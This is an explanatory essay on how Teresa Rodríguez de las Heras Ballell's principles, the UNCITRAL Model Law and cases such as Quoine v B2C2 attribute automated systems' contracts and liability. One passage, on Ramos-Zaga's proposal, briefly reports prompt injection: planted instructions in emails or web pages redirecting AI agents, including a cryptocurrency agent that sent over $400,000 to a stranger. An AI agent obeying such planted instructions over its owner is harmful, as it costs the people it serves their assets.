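# Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell on who answers for the actions of AI systems in private law

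## What problem does attribution solve when an AI system makes a contract?

Automated contracting is the use of computer systems to make or carry out contracts without a person reviewing each step. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022), in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, gives the example of a health insurance app. A customer fills in a health questionnaire and proposes to take out a policy. The app checks whether the customer is eligible, works out the premium, and accepts or rejects the proposal. If the app accepts, nobody at the insurer has read the questionnaire or decided anything about this customer. In her view, the app's decision counts as the insurer's own, so the insurer is the other party to the contract and must provide the cover.

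In law, attribution is a rule that treats an action carried out by a system as the action of a particular person. Here, it determines whose act the acceptance was. Much of her work depends on separating that question from two others that are easily confused with it: whether the policy is valid when no human agreed to it on the insurer's side, and who pays if the app does damage. Her 2022 principles have a separate rule for each of the three questions.

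A court might accept that automation does not invalidate the policy and still have to decide against whom the customer can enforce it, since a software developer and several data suppliers may also have had a hand in the app. Attribution settles this and the other legal effects of the app's decision. Liability, the duty to compensate for harm or loss, is a separate matter. Ordinarily, the app accepts, the insurer owes cover, and nobody has suffered any damage. If the app crashes and never replies, there is no decision to attribute and no policy, yet the customer may have lost something by going uninsured. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell places that kind of loss under her liability principle, which covers systems that fail to function or reach no decision.

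### Why automation is harder for contract law than email was

Contract law faced a similar problem when businesses began to contract by electronic message. It had developed around paper and face-to-face dealing, and it was unclear whether an electronic message could replace a signed letter. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, calls this a dilemma of form. The solution was functional equivalence, which gives an electronic message the same legal effect as paper if it performs the function that the law wanted paper to perform. The rules about what a contract is could stay the same because a person still made the decision and only the means of expressing it had changed.

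She argues that automated contracting poses a substantive dilemma. In the insurance case, the system produced both the decision and the message, so the message does not convey an underwriter's decision. Several of contract law's basic concepts (she lists capacity, consent, error, will, fault and intention) assume a human being who has them, and showing that electronic form is equivalent to paper does not supply that person.

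UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model legislation and treaties on international trade, draws the contrast less sharply. The guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated contracting as, in a sense, just electronic contracting with less human involvement, and notes that machines have long helped to form contracts. But it warns that this description can hide real obstacles when more autonomous AI systems make complex decisions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell concedes that "contracts without humans" may be an unrealistic or inaccurate picture. She uses this extreme case to test the limits of the existing rules.

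The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, and UNCITRAL's drafting supports her on one technical point. The Model Law contains no functional-equivalence provisions, which would require the automated act to have a paper-based or in-person counterpart. UNCITRAL reports that the drafters acknowledged, while preparing the law, that automated contracting does not always have a clear counterpart of this kind.

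### What the 2005 Convention left open

The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts had already dealt with such contracts. Its Article 12 covers contracts formed between an "automated message system" and a person, or between two such systems. Nobody may deny such a contract validity or enforceability merely because no human reviewed or took part in each individual act. Article 12 goes beyond the Convention's other provisions, which protect the electronic medium, by protecting contracts made without human intervention.

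The difficulty is that the reasoning behind the article assumes deterministic programming. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell draws attention to a passage in the explanatory note to the Convention, where UNCITRAL's secretariat explains that a system's actions belong to a person because the system can do only what its technical parameters allow. The secretariat expressly limited this account to the state of things "at present". It foresaw that AI systems might one day learn, modify their own instructions or set new objectives, and recognised that this would go beyond the idea of automation on which the article rests.

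A stock-control program shows why the assumption mattered. Suppose a retailer instructs it to reorder whenever fewer than a hundred units remain, provided the price is below a fixed ceiling. Every order follows from that instruction, so it is easy to treat the order as the retailer's own decision, made in advance. Suppose the retailer instead uses a system that has learned from past sales when to buy and how much to offer. The retailer chose to use the system but cannot point to an instruction that led to this order at this price, so the old explanation for treating the order as the retailer's act no longer fits.

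Article 12's weakness is in attribution. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell writes that learning systems "overwhelm" its solution, and Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, likewise finds that the earlier UNCITRAL texts fall short on AI's autonomy. That seems too strong as far as validity goes, because nothing in the wording of Article 12 requires a predictable system, and UNCITRAL considers the 2005 definition of an automated message system still apt for the systems in use today. But Article 12 protects the contract without specifying whose contract it is, and the explanation that filled this gap depended on programming. The 1996 UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce does have an attribution rule, but it also refers to a system "programmed by, or on behalf of," the sender. An insurer that licenses a model trained by somebody else fits those words awkwardly.

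The 2024 Model Law removes the assumption. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without a human having to review or intervene, and states that the programming may be deterministic or non-deterministic. It also has an article on attribution and a separate provision for unexpected outcomes.

### Automation neither invalidates nor excuses

The law must give an automated decision some effect before anyone can attribute it. Guiding Principle 2 of the 2022 paper provides for this through what Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell calls the principle of non-discrimination. It applies to automated decision-making (ADM), her wider term for processes that turn inputs into decisions, rankings or recommendations. As a general rule, no one may deny ADM legal effect, validity or enforceability "solely on the grounds that it is automated". Article 5 of the Model Law contains much the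 same rule for contracts.

The word "solely" limits the rule to objections based on automation itself. Neither the insurer nor the customer can escape the policy by pointing out that only the app approved it, but either can still challenge it on any ground that would defeat a policy sold in person. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell also infers from the rule that the parties need no prior agreement permitting automation. Electronic commerce likewise became fully usable only once its legal effect no longer depended on the parties having agreed beforehand to accept it.

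The parties may still agree to exclude machines. Somebody who commissions a novel or a weekly newspaper column may want a human to write it, and can put that in the contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell coins the term *intuitu homini* for such contracts, adapting *intuitu personae*, the legal term for contracts that depend on who the other party is.

Legislators can still forbid full automation for particular purposes, as the EU's Digital Services Act does when it requires qualified staff to supervise online platforms' decisions on users' complaints. They can also regulate how systems are built without regulating the contracts those systems make. Her example is a hypothetical law under which a digital shopping assistant must let consumers choose the main purchase criteria and switch off the buying function. A supplier that ignored the law could face an administrative penalty or a ban on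 sale, and neither would breach the non-discrimination rule. But she adds that the consumer's lack of control might also count against attributing the purchase to the consumer, or support a presumption of mistake. She does not say at this point how far rules about a system's design can affect the contracts it makes.

The companion rule, Guiding Principle 1, requires an operator (roughly, the business that benefits from the system's use and controls its risks) to ensure that the system complies with the laws that would apply to an equivalent non-automated process. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell admits that this might look too obvious to state, but she argues that it prevents businesses from escaping a legal duty by handing the task to software and gives designers a definite standard to build towards.

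Her 2022 paper illustrates the rule with a second insurance app, which pays travellers automatically when a flight is late or cancelled. The policy, however, contains exceptions that release the insurer or reduce the payment. If an exception depends on the weather, the app can take data from a meteorological agency. If it depends on a judgment that only a court or an expert can make, the designers must make the app wait for that judgment before reaching a final decision. Otherwise the app would apply different terms from those in the policy.

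The rule also enables the use of automated systems. EU crowdfunding law mentions automatic investing only in a recital and classes it as managing a portfolio of loans. On Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's reading, a system that follows the rules on portfolio management may invest without further permission. Article 10 of the Model Law is narrower. It prevents a party that has broken a rule of law from escaping the consequences merely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise, but it places no general duty on anyone to design systems that comply.

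Guiding Principle 1 works best for tasks that people did before machines. Insurers sold health policies long before apps existed, so it is clear which rules to carry over. The "equivalent" process is harder to identify when two learning systems negotiate faster than any human could follow, and here her rule faces the same lack of counterparts that UNCITRAL's drafters noticed. A rule of attribution is also needed to identify the insurer as the party that owes the cover, because neither principle does so.

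### Who wrote the rules, and what force they have

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell has worked on these questions in several roles, and it matters which one she held when a given text appeared. The European Law Institute's profile, *Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell*, lists her as a full professor at Carlos III, a delegate of Spain in UNCITRAL's Working Group IV on electronic commerce, and a member of the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. It also lists her as the current president of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body that drafts proposals for better European law. Orlando reported in *Pietro Sirena Is the New Vice-President of ELI* that the ELI's council had elected her to lead an executive committee due to take office in September 2025.

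The 2022 principles are the closest thing she has to a code of her own. She prepared them with input from members of the European Law Institute (ELI), and the ELI Council adopted them. They belong to a series of short "innovation papers", which need not rest on comprehensive research and may be tentative, according to the *ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*.

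The Model Law is not evidence of her personal views. She was one delegate among many in the negotiations between states, and UNCITRAL adopted the text by consensus in July 2024. In late 2022, a few months after her principles came out, the working group drafted principles on legal recognition, compliance with the law and attribution, which are also the subjects of her first three. This overlap does not establish that she supplied them. UNCITRAL's drafting history describes distilling principles from existing UNCITRAL texts and developing additional ones, and it mentions ELI as a partner in an online event in January 2023.

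Her more recent work for the European Law Institute (ELI) is joint. She was a reporter, one of the people who lead the drafting, for the 2025 rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers, alongside Christoph Busch, Marie Jull Sørensen and Christian Twigg-Flesner. She and Twigg-Flesner are now preparing clauses that businesses can copy into their own contracts. This work is part of the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* project, which ELI runs in collaboration with UNCITRAL until March 2027. The latest draft is Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (2026).

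| Text | Date | Her part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI Guiding Principles on automated decision-making | May 2022 | Author | Proposal adopted by ELI; not law |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting | Adopted July 2024; published with its guide in 2025 | One of many national delegates in the working group | Template; binds no one unless a state enacts it |
| *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency* | 2025 | Sole author | Academic article |
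| ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts | 2025 | Co-reporter | Model for legislation |
| Model Contract Terms for businesses | Version 7, May 2026 | Co-reporter | Working draft without ELI approval; binds only parties who adopt the clauses |

None of these is binding law in itself. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) only recommends that states give the Model Law "favourable consideration". No state appears to have enacted it so far, though the official record is limited. UNCITRAL's overview of which states have adopted its texts (version of 26 May 2025) has no column for the Model Law. A year later, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still expected legislation to take time, so they offered contract clauses for use in the meantime.

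The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers automated contracting and, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, is meant to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, though it too is only a model. In April 2026, the European Commission began looking for experts to help develop voluntary model clauses and guidance for AI-driven contracts, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission*. Model laws can spread widely over time. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce by the time it adopted the 2024 text.

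## To whom is the action attributed, and why not to the AI system itself?

Guiding Principle 3 of the 2022 paper treats a decision made by ADM as the operator's own. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell gives the example of a recruitment programme that ranks job applicants, draws up a shortlist, chooses one candidate and automatically sends that person an offer. The choice is the company's because the company is the operator.

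The company therefore bears the legal consequences, so a candidate who accepts the offer has a contract with the company, not with the firm that wrote the software. An online platform likewise bears the consequences of decisions that need no acceptance, such as when its system demotes a seller in its rankings. The company cannot disown the offer on the grounds that a machine made it, an outside developer built the machine, or somebody else supplied the data. A malfunction alone does not stop the offer from being attributed to the company, though it may give the company a defence of mistake.

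The company can still try to recover its losses from whoever caused them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's 2022 slide presentation, *ELI Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making*, shows that the operator may have recourse against a producer for a defect and against a contractual supplier for lack of conformity. Those claims are between businesses, and the candidate need not wait for them.

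### The control-and-benefit test

The rule works only if it is clear who the operator is. For Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, the operator is whoever controls the risks of operating the system in a particular activity and also benefits from its operation. This test follows a 2019 report on liability for AI by the European Commission expert group to which she belonged. The group devised it to decide who should compensate for damage, and her 2022 paper also uses it to decide to whom a system's decision should be attributed.

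She gives two reasons for the test, both in her commentary on Guiding Principle 7, which allocates the risk of damage to the operator. Whoever controls the system is best placed to assess and prevent the risks, and has an incentive to do so if it must bear them. Whoever profits from an automated activity can also reasonably be expected to bear its risks. If a university delivers parcels across its campus by drone and one crashes through a window, the university bears the risk, although the drone's producer may also be liable if the drone was defective.

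Guiding Principle 7 is milder than its wording suggests. Following a 2020 European Parliament resolution, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell limits strict liability to high-risk systems, whose operators are liable even without fault. Liability for all other systems depends on fault, so a careful operator may owe nothing. Attribution does not depend on risk or fault, so a job offer made by software is the company's offer, however carefully the company chose the software.

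EU legislation has since concentrated on producers. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, explains that Directive 2024/2853 treats software and AI systems as products and keeps manufacturers liable for defects in learning algorithms under their control. No general EU rule makes operators liable as such, so a claim against the business using the system still depends mainly on national law.

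The two reasons justify attribution better for damage than for contracts. An insurer that must honour every policy its app sells has good cause to test the app, so the argument from prevention applies to contracts too. But attribution also gives the operator rights, such as the insurer's right to the premium, and risk prevention does not explain these rights. The argument from benefit comes closer to explaining them, but Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell does not develop it for this purpose.

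The test can also point to more than one business. In her example of a smart-home system that floods a garden, the operator is the company that supplies the system, since it controls the software and profits from selling and licensing it. A recruitment vendor that hosts its programme, keeps retraining it and charges for each hire also seems to qualify. The 2019 report distinguished a "frontend operator", which decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", which keeps defining its features and supporting it. Two operators can share the cost of property damage, but a job candidate needs to know which of them is the employer. Her definition matches the frontend operator, so it gives the right answer here. She adds that the contracts between the businesses can help to confirm who the operator is, though the candidate will rarely have seen them.

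### Operator or user?

The Model Law avoids the problem because its attribution rules do not depend on who the operator is. Under Article 7, any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on applies first. If they have not agreed on one, Article 7(2) attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that this means the person with the strongest link to the particular action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who gained from the action, what kind of contract it was and what is customary in the trade. Control and benefit are therefore only two considerations among several. The user need not know about each operation the system carries out. It also does not matter who runs the system, because the drafters assumed that businesses would often contract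 through third parties' systems.

A shared platform shows the difference between the two formulas. Suppose a wholesale marketplace has a system that negotiates for both buyers and sellers. Each side enters its limits, and the system settles a price and concludes the sale. The marketplace built the system, controls it and takes a commission. On a literal reading of Guiding Principle 3, the marketplace is the operator, so the decisions to buy and to sell are both attributed to it. That makes it both the buyer and the seller of goods it never owned.

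Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's commentary ties control and benefit to a particular activity, and attributes a decision to the operator that uses the system to make or support its own decisions. Buying is the buyer's activity, so the purchase should be attributed to the buyer. But the buyer has little control over the system beyond setting a few limits, and on this reading the operator is identified by use.

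Article 7(2) reaches that result directly. The seller uses the system to sell and the buyer uses it to buy, so each is responsible for its own side of the contract. When the marketplace uses the same system to suspend a trader's account, the suspension is attributed to the marketplace. The rule also works for platforms that have several roles. Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell discusses in her 2025 article, executed its users' trades automatically and also traded on its own exchange. Orders it placed as a trader would be attributed to it, but it would not be a party to trades between its users.

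Neither formula determines whose action it is when the system calculates a single price for both sides. The marketplace's rules could settle that in advance, which is one reason Article 7 gives priority to agreed procedures.

Article 7(2) therefore seems the better rule for contracts. It is also wider, since it applies to any "person". The 2022 definition of an operator covers only professional or business activity, so it leaves out a consumer who uses a digital assistant to shop.

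### Electronic personhood

Both formulas attribute the action to a person behind the system. Electronic personhood would instead give the system itself legal rights and duties. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee raised the idea in 2017 as one of several solutions for the Commission to consider. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, quotes the wording, under which the most sophisticated robots might in the long run have "the status of electronic persons" and make good any damage they cause. The committee also suggested, more tentatively, that this status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions, a situation closer to contracting than causing damage is.

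In the 2022 principles and the 2025 article, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell implicitly rejects this idea. She considers the operator, the programmer, the distributor and the suppliers of data as candidates, but never the system. In 2025 she also described it as "rather unlikely" that contract law would refuse to absorb automated actions and leave them to a parallel regime of "AI agency", though she does not argue for this prediction at any length. The 2019 expert group was more explicit, concluding that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability.

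In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL also describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and explains that the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, however, writes freely in her own principles of decisions "adopted by ADM", which suggests that she does not think the word "decision" implies that a machine has a will.

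The Spanish civil lawyer Marta Pérez Escolar makes a fuller argument in *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). She argues that damage occurs because somebody has created a risk for somebody's benefit, and that an adequate law of civil liability can deal with that without inventing a new person. This is close to the reasoning behind the control-and-benefit test. She reports that the EU has abandoned the idea of "e-personality", but expects it could return as the technology develops.

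Patent law has shown that the legal effects of a machine's work can go to a person without the machine becoming a legal person. Stephen Thaler, the owner of an AI system called DABUS, named it as the inventor in patent applications in several countries. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that only a person could be an inventor, but in 2021 an Australian judge, Justice Beach, had been willing to let the application name DABUS as inventor while the patent rights went to the system's owner. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell notes that this approach needed only a formula for attribution and gave the machine neither legal personality nor any rights.

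An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2022 on the basis that patentable inventions come from human action, and she calls Beach's interpretation "generous". So the case is not authority for her rule. Beach also relied on ownership and possession, whereas she would ask about control and benefit. Patent law raises a further difficulty that she can avoid in contract law, because a patent application must name an inventor, while an insurance policy can be valid without anyone identifying the individual who thought of its terms.

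### Agency law

Agency law might offer a middle way. When an employee buys stock for a shop with the shop's authority, the shop is the buyer and the employee is not a party to the purchase. In a 2009 article, *Artificial Agents and the Contracting Problem*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed applying this analysis to software. The user would be the principal and would be bound by any contract the system made within the authority the user had given it.

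This approach is attractive because authority has limits. Suppose a hospital allows its purchasing system to spend up to €10,000 and the system orders €90,000 worth of gloves. Under ordinary agency principles, the order would not bind the hospital unless the hospital had led the supplier to believe that the system could spend that much. Under Guiding Principle 3, the order is the hospital's either way, and the hospital must rely on the law of mistake to avoid the contract. Agency law would thus exclude some contracts at the attribution stage, where she attributes all of them.

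Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell has been wary of the analogy with agency but has not set out a case against it. One of her 2022 slides labels the system "Algorithmic Agent / Delegate" and places "Consumer – Principal?" beside it. In the 2025 article, which cites Chopra and White in a footnote, she remarks that calling digital assistants "agents" sets off "a highly controversial debate" about whether agency law applies, but she does not take the debate further.

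The detailed objections come from other scholars. *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 article that uses agency law only as an analytical lens, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. It quotes a 2006 legal commentary that called computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and Bellia, who argued that the relationship between a user and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent.

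A human agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal duties and may have to compensate a third party for exceeding the authority given. Software cannot agree to anything and has no money to pay compensation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises what it calls the "duck test", pointing out that looking and behaving like an agent is not enough to make software a legal agent. The article also describes how Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument.

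Scholars disagree about whether greater autonomy strengthens the analogy between AI systems and legal agents. *Governing AI Agents* raises the possibility that the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as systems become more autonomous. It also quotes Chesterman, who thinks that agency stops being useful just when speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give Chesterman some support. They observe that Chopra and White's 2011 book dealt with sophisticated but predictable tools, whose actions lawyers could trace to human instructions. If a user has given a system only a broad goal, it may be impossible to say what authority the system had.

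UNCITRAL states that Article 7 does not displace agency law, and that the person using a system may well be acting for somebody else. If a broker uses a system to buy grain for a client, Article 7(2) can attribute the purchase to the broker. Agency law then determines whether the client is bound, and the system does not have to be anyone's agent.

### A fund without a full legal person

The most serious rival to her approach is a proposal by Ramos-Zaga, a Peruvian legal scholar, to give AI agents that can act on other people's assets a "limited technical subjectivity" short of full personhood. An agent would have no personality rights and could not sue, but it would have a segregated pool of assets, which the business deploying it would have to fund. The required amount would depend on what the agent could access, such as files or bank accounts, and on how much it dealt with third parties.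 Compulsory insurance would supplement the pool. Victims would claim first against the pool, and then against the model's provider and the deployer according to what each had contributed to the damage.

Ramos-Zaga's argument directly challenges control as a basis for liability. A language model processes its owner's instructions and text from strangers in the same way, so an outsider can redirect the agent by planting instructions in an email or a web page. He cites research in which such attacks succeeded between 50% and 84% of the time, depending on the configuration. He also mentions a cryptocurrency agent that sent more than $400,000 to a stranger who had asked for it on social media. He argues that if no amount of diligence can prevent this, it is hard to base liability on the owner's supervision.

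Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell has a good reply on contracts. The proposal is about compensation, and a pool of money cannot employ the successful candidate or insure the customer, so somebody still has to be the other party to the contract. Control in her sense also does not require supervision of every decision, which she accepts would defeat the purpose of automation. The deployer chooses whether the agent can reach a bank account. Ramos-Zaga's formula for the contribution depends on that choice, so he too treats the deployer as controlling the scale of the risk.

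Her position on damage is weaker. If the system is not high-risk and the operator took every reasonable precaution, fault-based liability may leave the victim of such an attack without compensation, whereas the pool would pay. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring operators to carry insurance. Ramos-Zaga compares his own insurance requirement to compulsory motor insurance, which does not require treating the car as a legal subject.

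A separate fund has a clearer advantage when there is no operator left. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes "orphan" agents whose deployer has dissolved, died, concealed its identity or never existed as a legal person. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's rule specifies what kind of person should answer for such an agent, but it doesn't help when no such person exists or can be found. The article's solution is to bar an agent from transacting unless a register links it to a responsible legal person. A fund could also outlast the company that paid into it, but only if someone had made the company pay before it launched the agent.

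## What happens when the system makes a mistake?

Suppose the recruitment programme misreads a spreadsheet and sends the job offer to the candidate it ranked last. In her commentary on Guiding Principle 3, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell still treats the offer as the company's. But if the company proves that the offer resulted from a system failure, inaccurate data or interference by a third party, even though it had taken due care to prevent this, it has shown an excusable mistake. That may make the offer void (of no effect) or voidable (valid until the company has it set aside), and it may also excuse the company from liability for damage.

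The order of the steps determines who has to prove what. The candidate only has to show that the offer came from a system the company was using. The company then has to explain what went wrong, and if nobody can find the cause, the offer stands. If a malfunction prevented attribution, the candidate might instead have to show that the software had worked properly, which only the company and its suppliers can know.

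This gives operators a reason to keep good records. Guiding Principle 5 requires them to use systems that let them trace any decision when necessary, for example to provide evidence in court. In damages claims, the European Commission's 2019 expert group went further and proposed that missing logs should create a presumption against the operator. The operator could then claim against a producer that had failed to build in logging. Such a presumption would add little to the mistake defence, since an operator without logs will struggle to prove its case anyway.

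Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell leaves it to the applicable law to determine which mistakes are serious enough to affect a contract and whether they make it void or voidable. She also doesn't discuss what the other party knew. In some legal systems that knowledge is the main issue, as a dispute over cryptocurrency trades in Singapore shows.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

As far as the judges knew, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was the first case in which anyone had raised this kind of mistake defence against contracts made by trading algorithms. On 13 April 2017, the exchange Quoine changed the passwords for several of its systems but forgot to update the program that placed Quoine's own orders. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By one estimate,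 Quoine had accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept its market liquid. Over the next six days, the list of open orders shrank.

B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to trade on the exchange. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders already listed. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it would keep running if there were too few orders. On 19 April, the fallback price took effect. Meanwhile, the exchange's own system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's.

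The two programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin per ether or slightly less, when the market price was around 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether that was normally worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

B2C2 won by four judges to one. Under the exchange's terms, an order was irreversible once filled, and the majority held that this bound Quoine as well as its users. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website warning that the exchange might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges replied that Quoine could not change its contract by posting a document without telling users that it contained a new term. Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades themselves were void or voidable for mistake. Quoine was not a party to the trades, but the court assumed, without deciding, that it could rely on this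 defence.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

In Singapore, a party cannot escape a contract just by proving it was mistaken. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Under the more flexible rules of equity, the contract may be voidable if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

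The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace the trades back to the person who had determined the price. They considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

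The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice, had chosen it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had given little thought to how anyone might come to accept it. The majority added that the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades, because both programs had handled the price as intended.

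Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the common-law defence failed but would have set the trades aside in equity. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would have suspected a malfunction, as Boonen himself did when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Undoing the trades would have harmed no third party, and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

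The majority objected that traders who let programs contract for them have chosen not to check the terms before each trade, and that a court should not let them do so afterwards. Mance's result is more attractive on these facts, because the price was 250 times too high and everyone who saw it knew at once that something had broken. But if the price were only three times the market price, traders would have to guess whether a court would see a breakdown or just a bad bargain.

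Guiding Principle 3 might have led to a different result from the majority's. The purchases would be attributed to the two customers if they count as the operators, which is uncertain because the exchange controlled the software. They could then point to a system failure they had no means of preventing. Had Quoine been the buyer, it would have had to explain why forgetting to update its own program was consistent with due care. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's defence depends on the operator's care, whereas in Singapore a mistaken party's carelessness does not by itself rule out relief in equity.

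### Agreeing in advance who bears the risk

In *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025) focuses more on the clause that made completed orders irreversible than on Boonen's state of mind. She asks whether the traders had agreed that a trade could not be undone for any reason, including a mistake. (She calls Quoine the plaintiff, but B2C2 sued.)

She offers two readings of the clause. The narrower one is based on EU law on payment and securities settlement, which prevents participants from revoking completed transfers because undoing one could disrupt many others. A participant can still claim its money back after a fraud or technical error, as long as the transfer itself stands. On this reading, the buyers on Quoine's exchange could not have reversed the trades but might have claimed restitution or compensation. On the broader reading, the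 traders had accepted the whole risk of mistake in exchange for a market they could rely on.

The narrower reading would have been little help to the buyers in Singapore, where the majority held that B2C2 had not been unjustly enriched because the trades were valid contracts. Parties who want trades to stand but windfalls to be repaid would be wise to include a right to repayment in their agreement.

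The ambitious reading has better support. The trial judge thought the clause clearly apportioned risk, and the majority stressed that the traders had not bargained for any right to review their trades. But the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on the clause to decide whether Quoine had a contractual right to cancel, then considered mistake separately. It did not treat the clause as a waiver of the mistake defence. Mance came closest to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's question when he asked whether the parties had accepted the risk of such an event, and he thought they had not.

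Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell concludes that parties cannot always change the rules on mistake by agreement, but she sees no reason to reject such agreements outright. They might restrict the grounds for undoing an automated transaction, extend the time for challenging it, or require a human to review it before it takes effect. Some limits on these agreements protect the parties themselves, and others protect third parties who would suffer if private agreements made it uncertain which contracts were valid.

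She does not say where these limits lie, and they may affect different clauses. Third parties are most at risk from clauses that make trades easier to cancel. For example, somebody who had bought B2C2's bitcoin that night would have been safer with the irreversibility clause than with a power to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The parties mainly need protection from clauses that make trades harder to cancel, such as small print that makes every mistaken purchase by a consumer final.

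She also points out that Quoine reversed trades it was not a party to, which it could do because it controlled the technology. A clause on mistake therefore needs to specify who may cancel a transaction as well as when.

### What if nobody programmed the price?

The majority's test depends on a programmer having chosen the price. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, argue that it becomes increasingly hard to apply to systems that learn. These may give different outputs for the same input and change their behaviour as new data arrives, and other software may have written some of their code. Boonen could explain why he chose 10 bitcoin, but the developer of a learning system may never have considered the price it offers, let alone whether only a mistaken person would accept it.

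Cheong and Zou would rely more on the law of unconscionability, especially statutory versions such as an Australian rule that lets courts examine a business's whole system of conduct. They also report two proposals that stay within the law of mistake. Harsimar Dhanoa would focus on what the contracting party knew, including its part in selecting and deploying the program. Vincent Ooi would leave the risk of software failure with the party that deployed the software, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

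Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's 2022 approach avoids the problem on the operator's side because it doesn't depend on a programmer's intentions. An insurer whose app undercharges a customer has to prove what caused the low premium and what precautions it took. For example, the insurer might show that a data supplier sent the wrong dates of birth and that the insurer had regularly tested the supplier's data. This works whether or not the pricing model learns. If the insurer cannot explain the premium at all, it cannot prove that a failure caused it, so the system's opacity counts against the business that chose to use the system.

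Her approach does not settle whose knowledge a court should examine if the customer's own learning assistant accepted the policy and the applicable law also requires that the customer knew or should have known of the mistake. Mance's test works better here, because a judge does not need to know how either system reached its decision to ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the premium.

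The parties can avoid the question in their contract, for example by letting either side cancel a trade at more than twice the market price, but only if they think of it beforehand. Her defence requires something to have gone wrong, so it does not obviously apply when a learning system works as designed and still makes a terrible offer.

### When the system performs the contract badly

Systems also carry out contracts that people have made. In her 2025 article, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell considers whether performance can be defective merely because a machine did the work, when the contract has no term on automated performance. She sees little difficulty with deliveries, payments and access to online services, but is less certain about financial advice prepared with AI, an audit report produced by an automated system, or a contract drafted by ChatGPT.

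She applies the non-discrimination rule firmly and concludes that automation alone is not a defect, even in these cases. Whether the work meets the contract then depends on how carefully the provider selected, maintained and supervised the system. An auditor who used to examine the accounts with care must now choose the software with care, keep it up to date and monitor its work. The auditor's records of tests and updates could also serve as the evidence of due diligence that an operator needs to prove an excusable mistake.

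This standard suits contracts in which the provider promises to take care, but it is less suitable when the provider promises a result. If a buyer's software pays the wrong account, the seller still has not received the money, however carefully the buyer chose the software. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell does not separate the two kinds of promise, although payment and delivery are among her examples of tasks that businesses automate.

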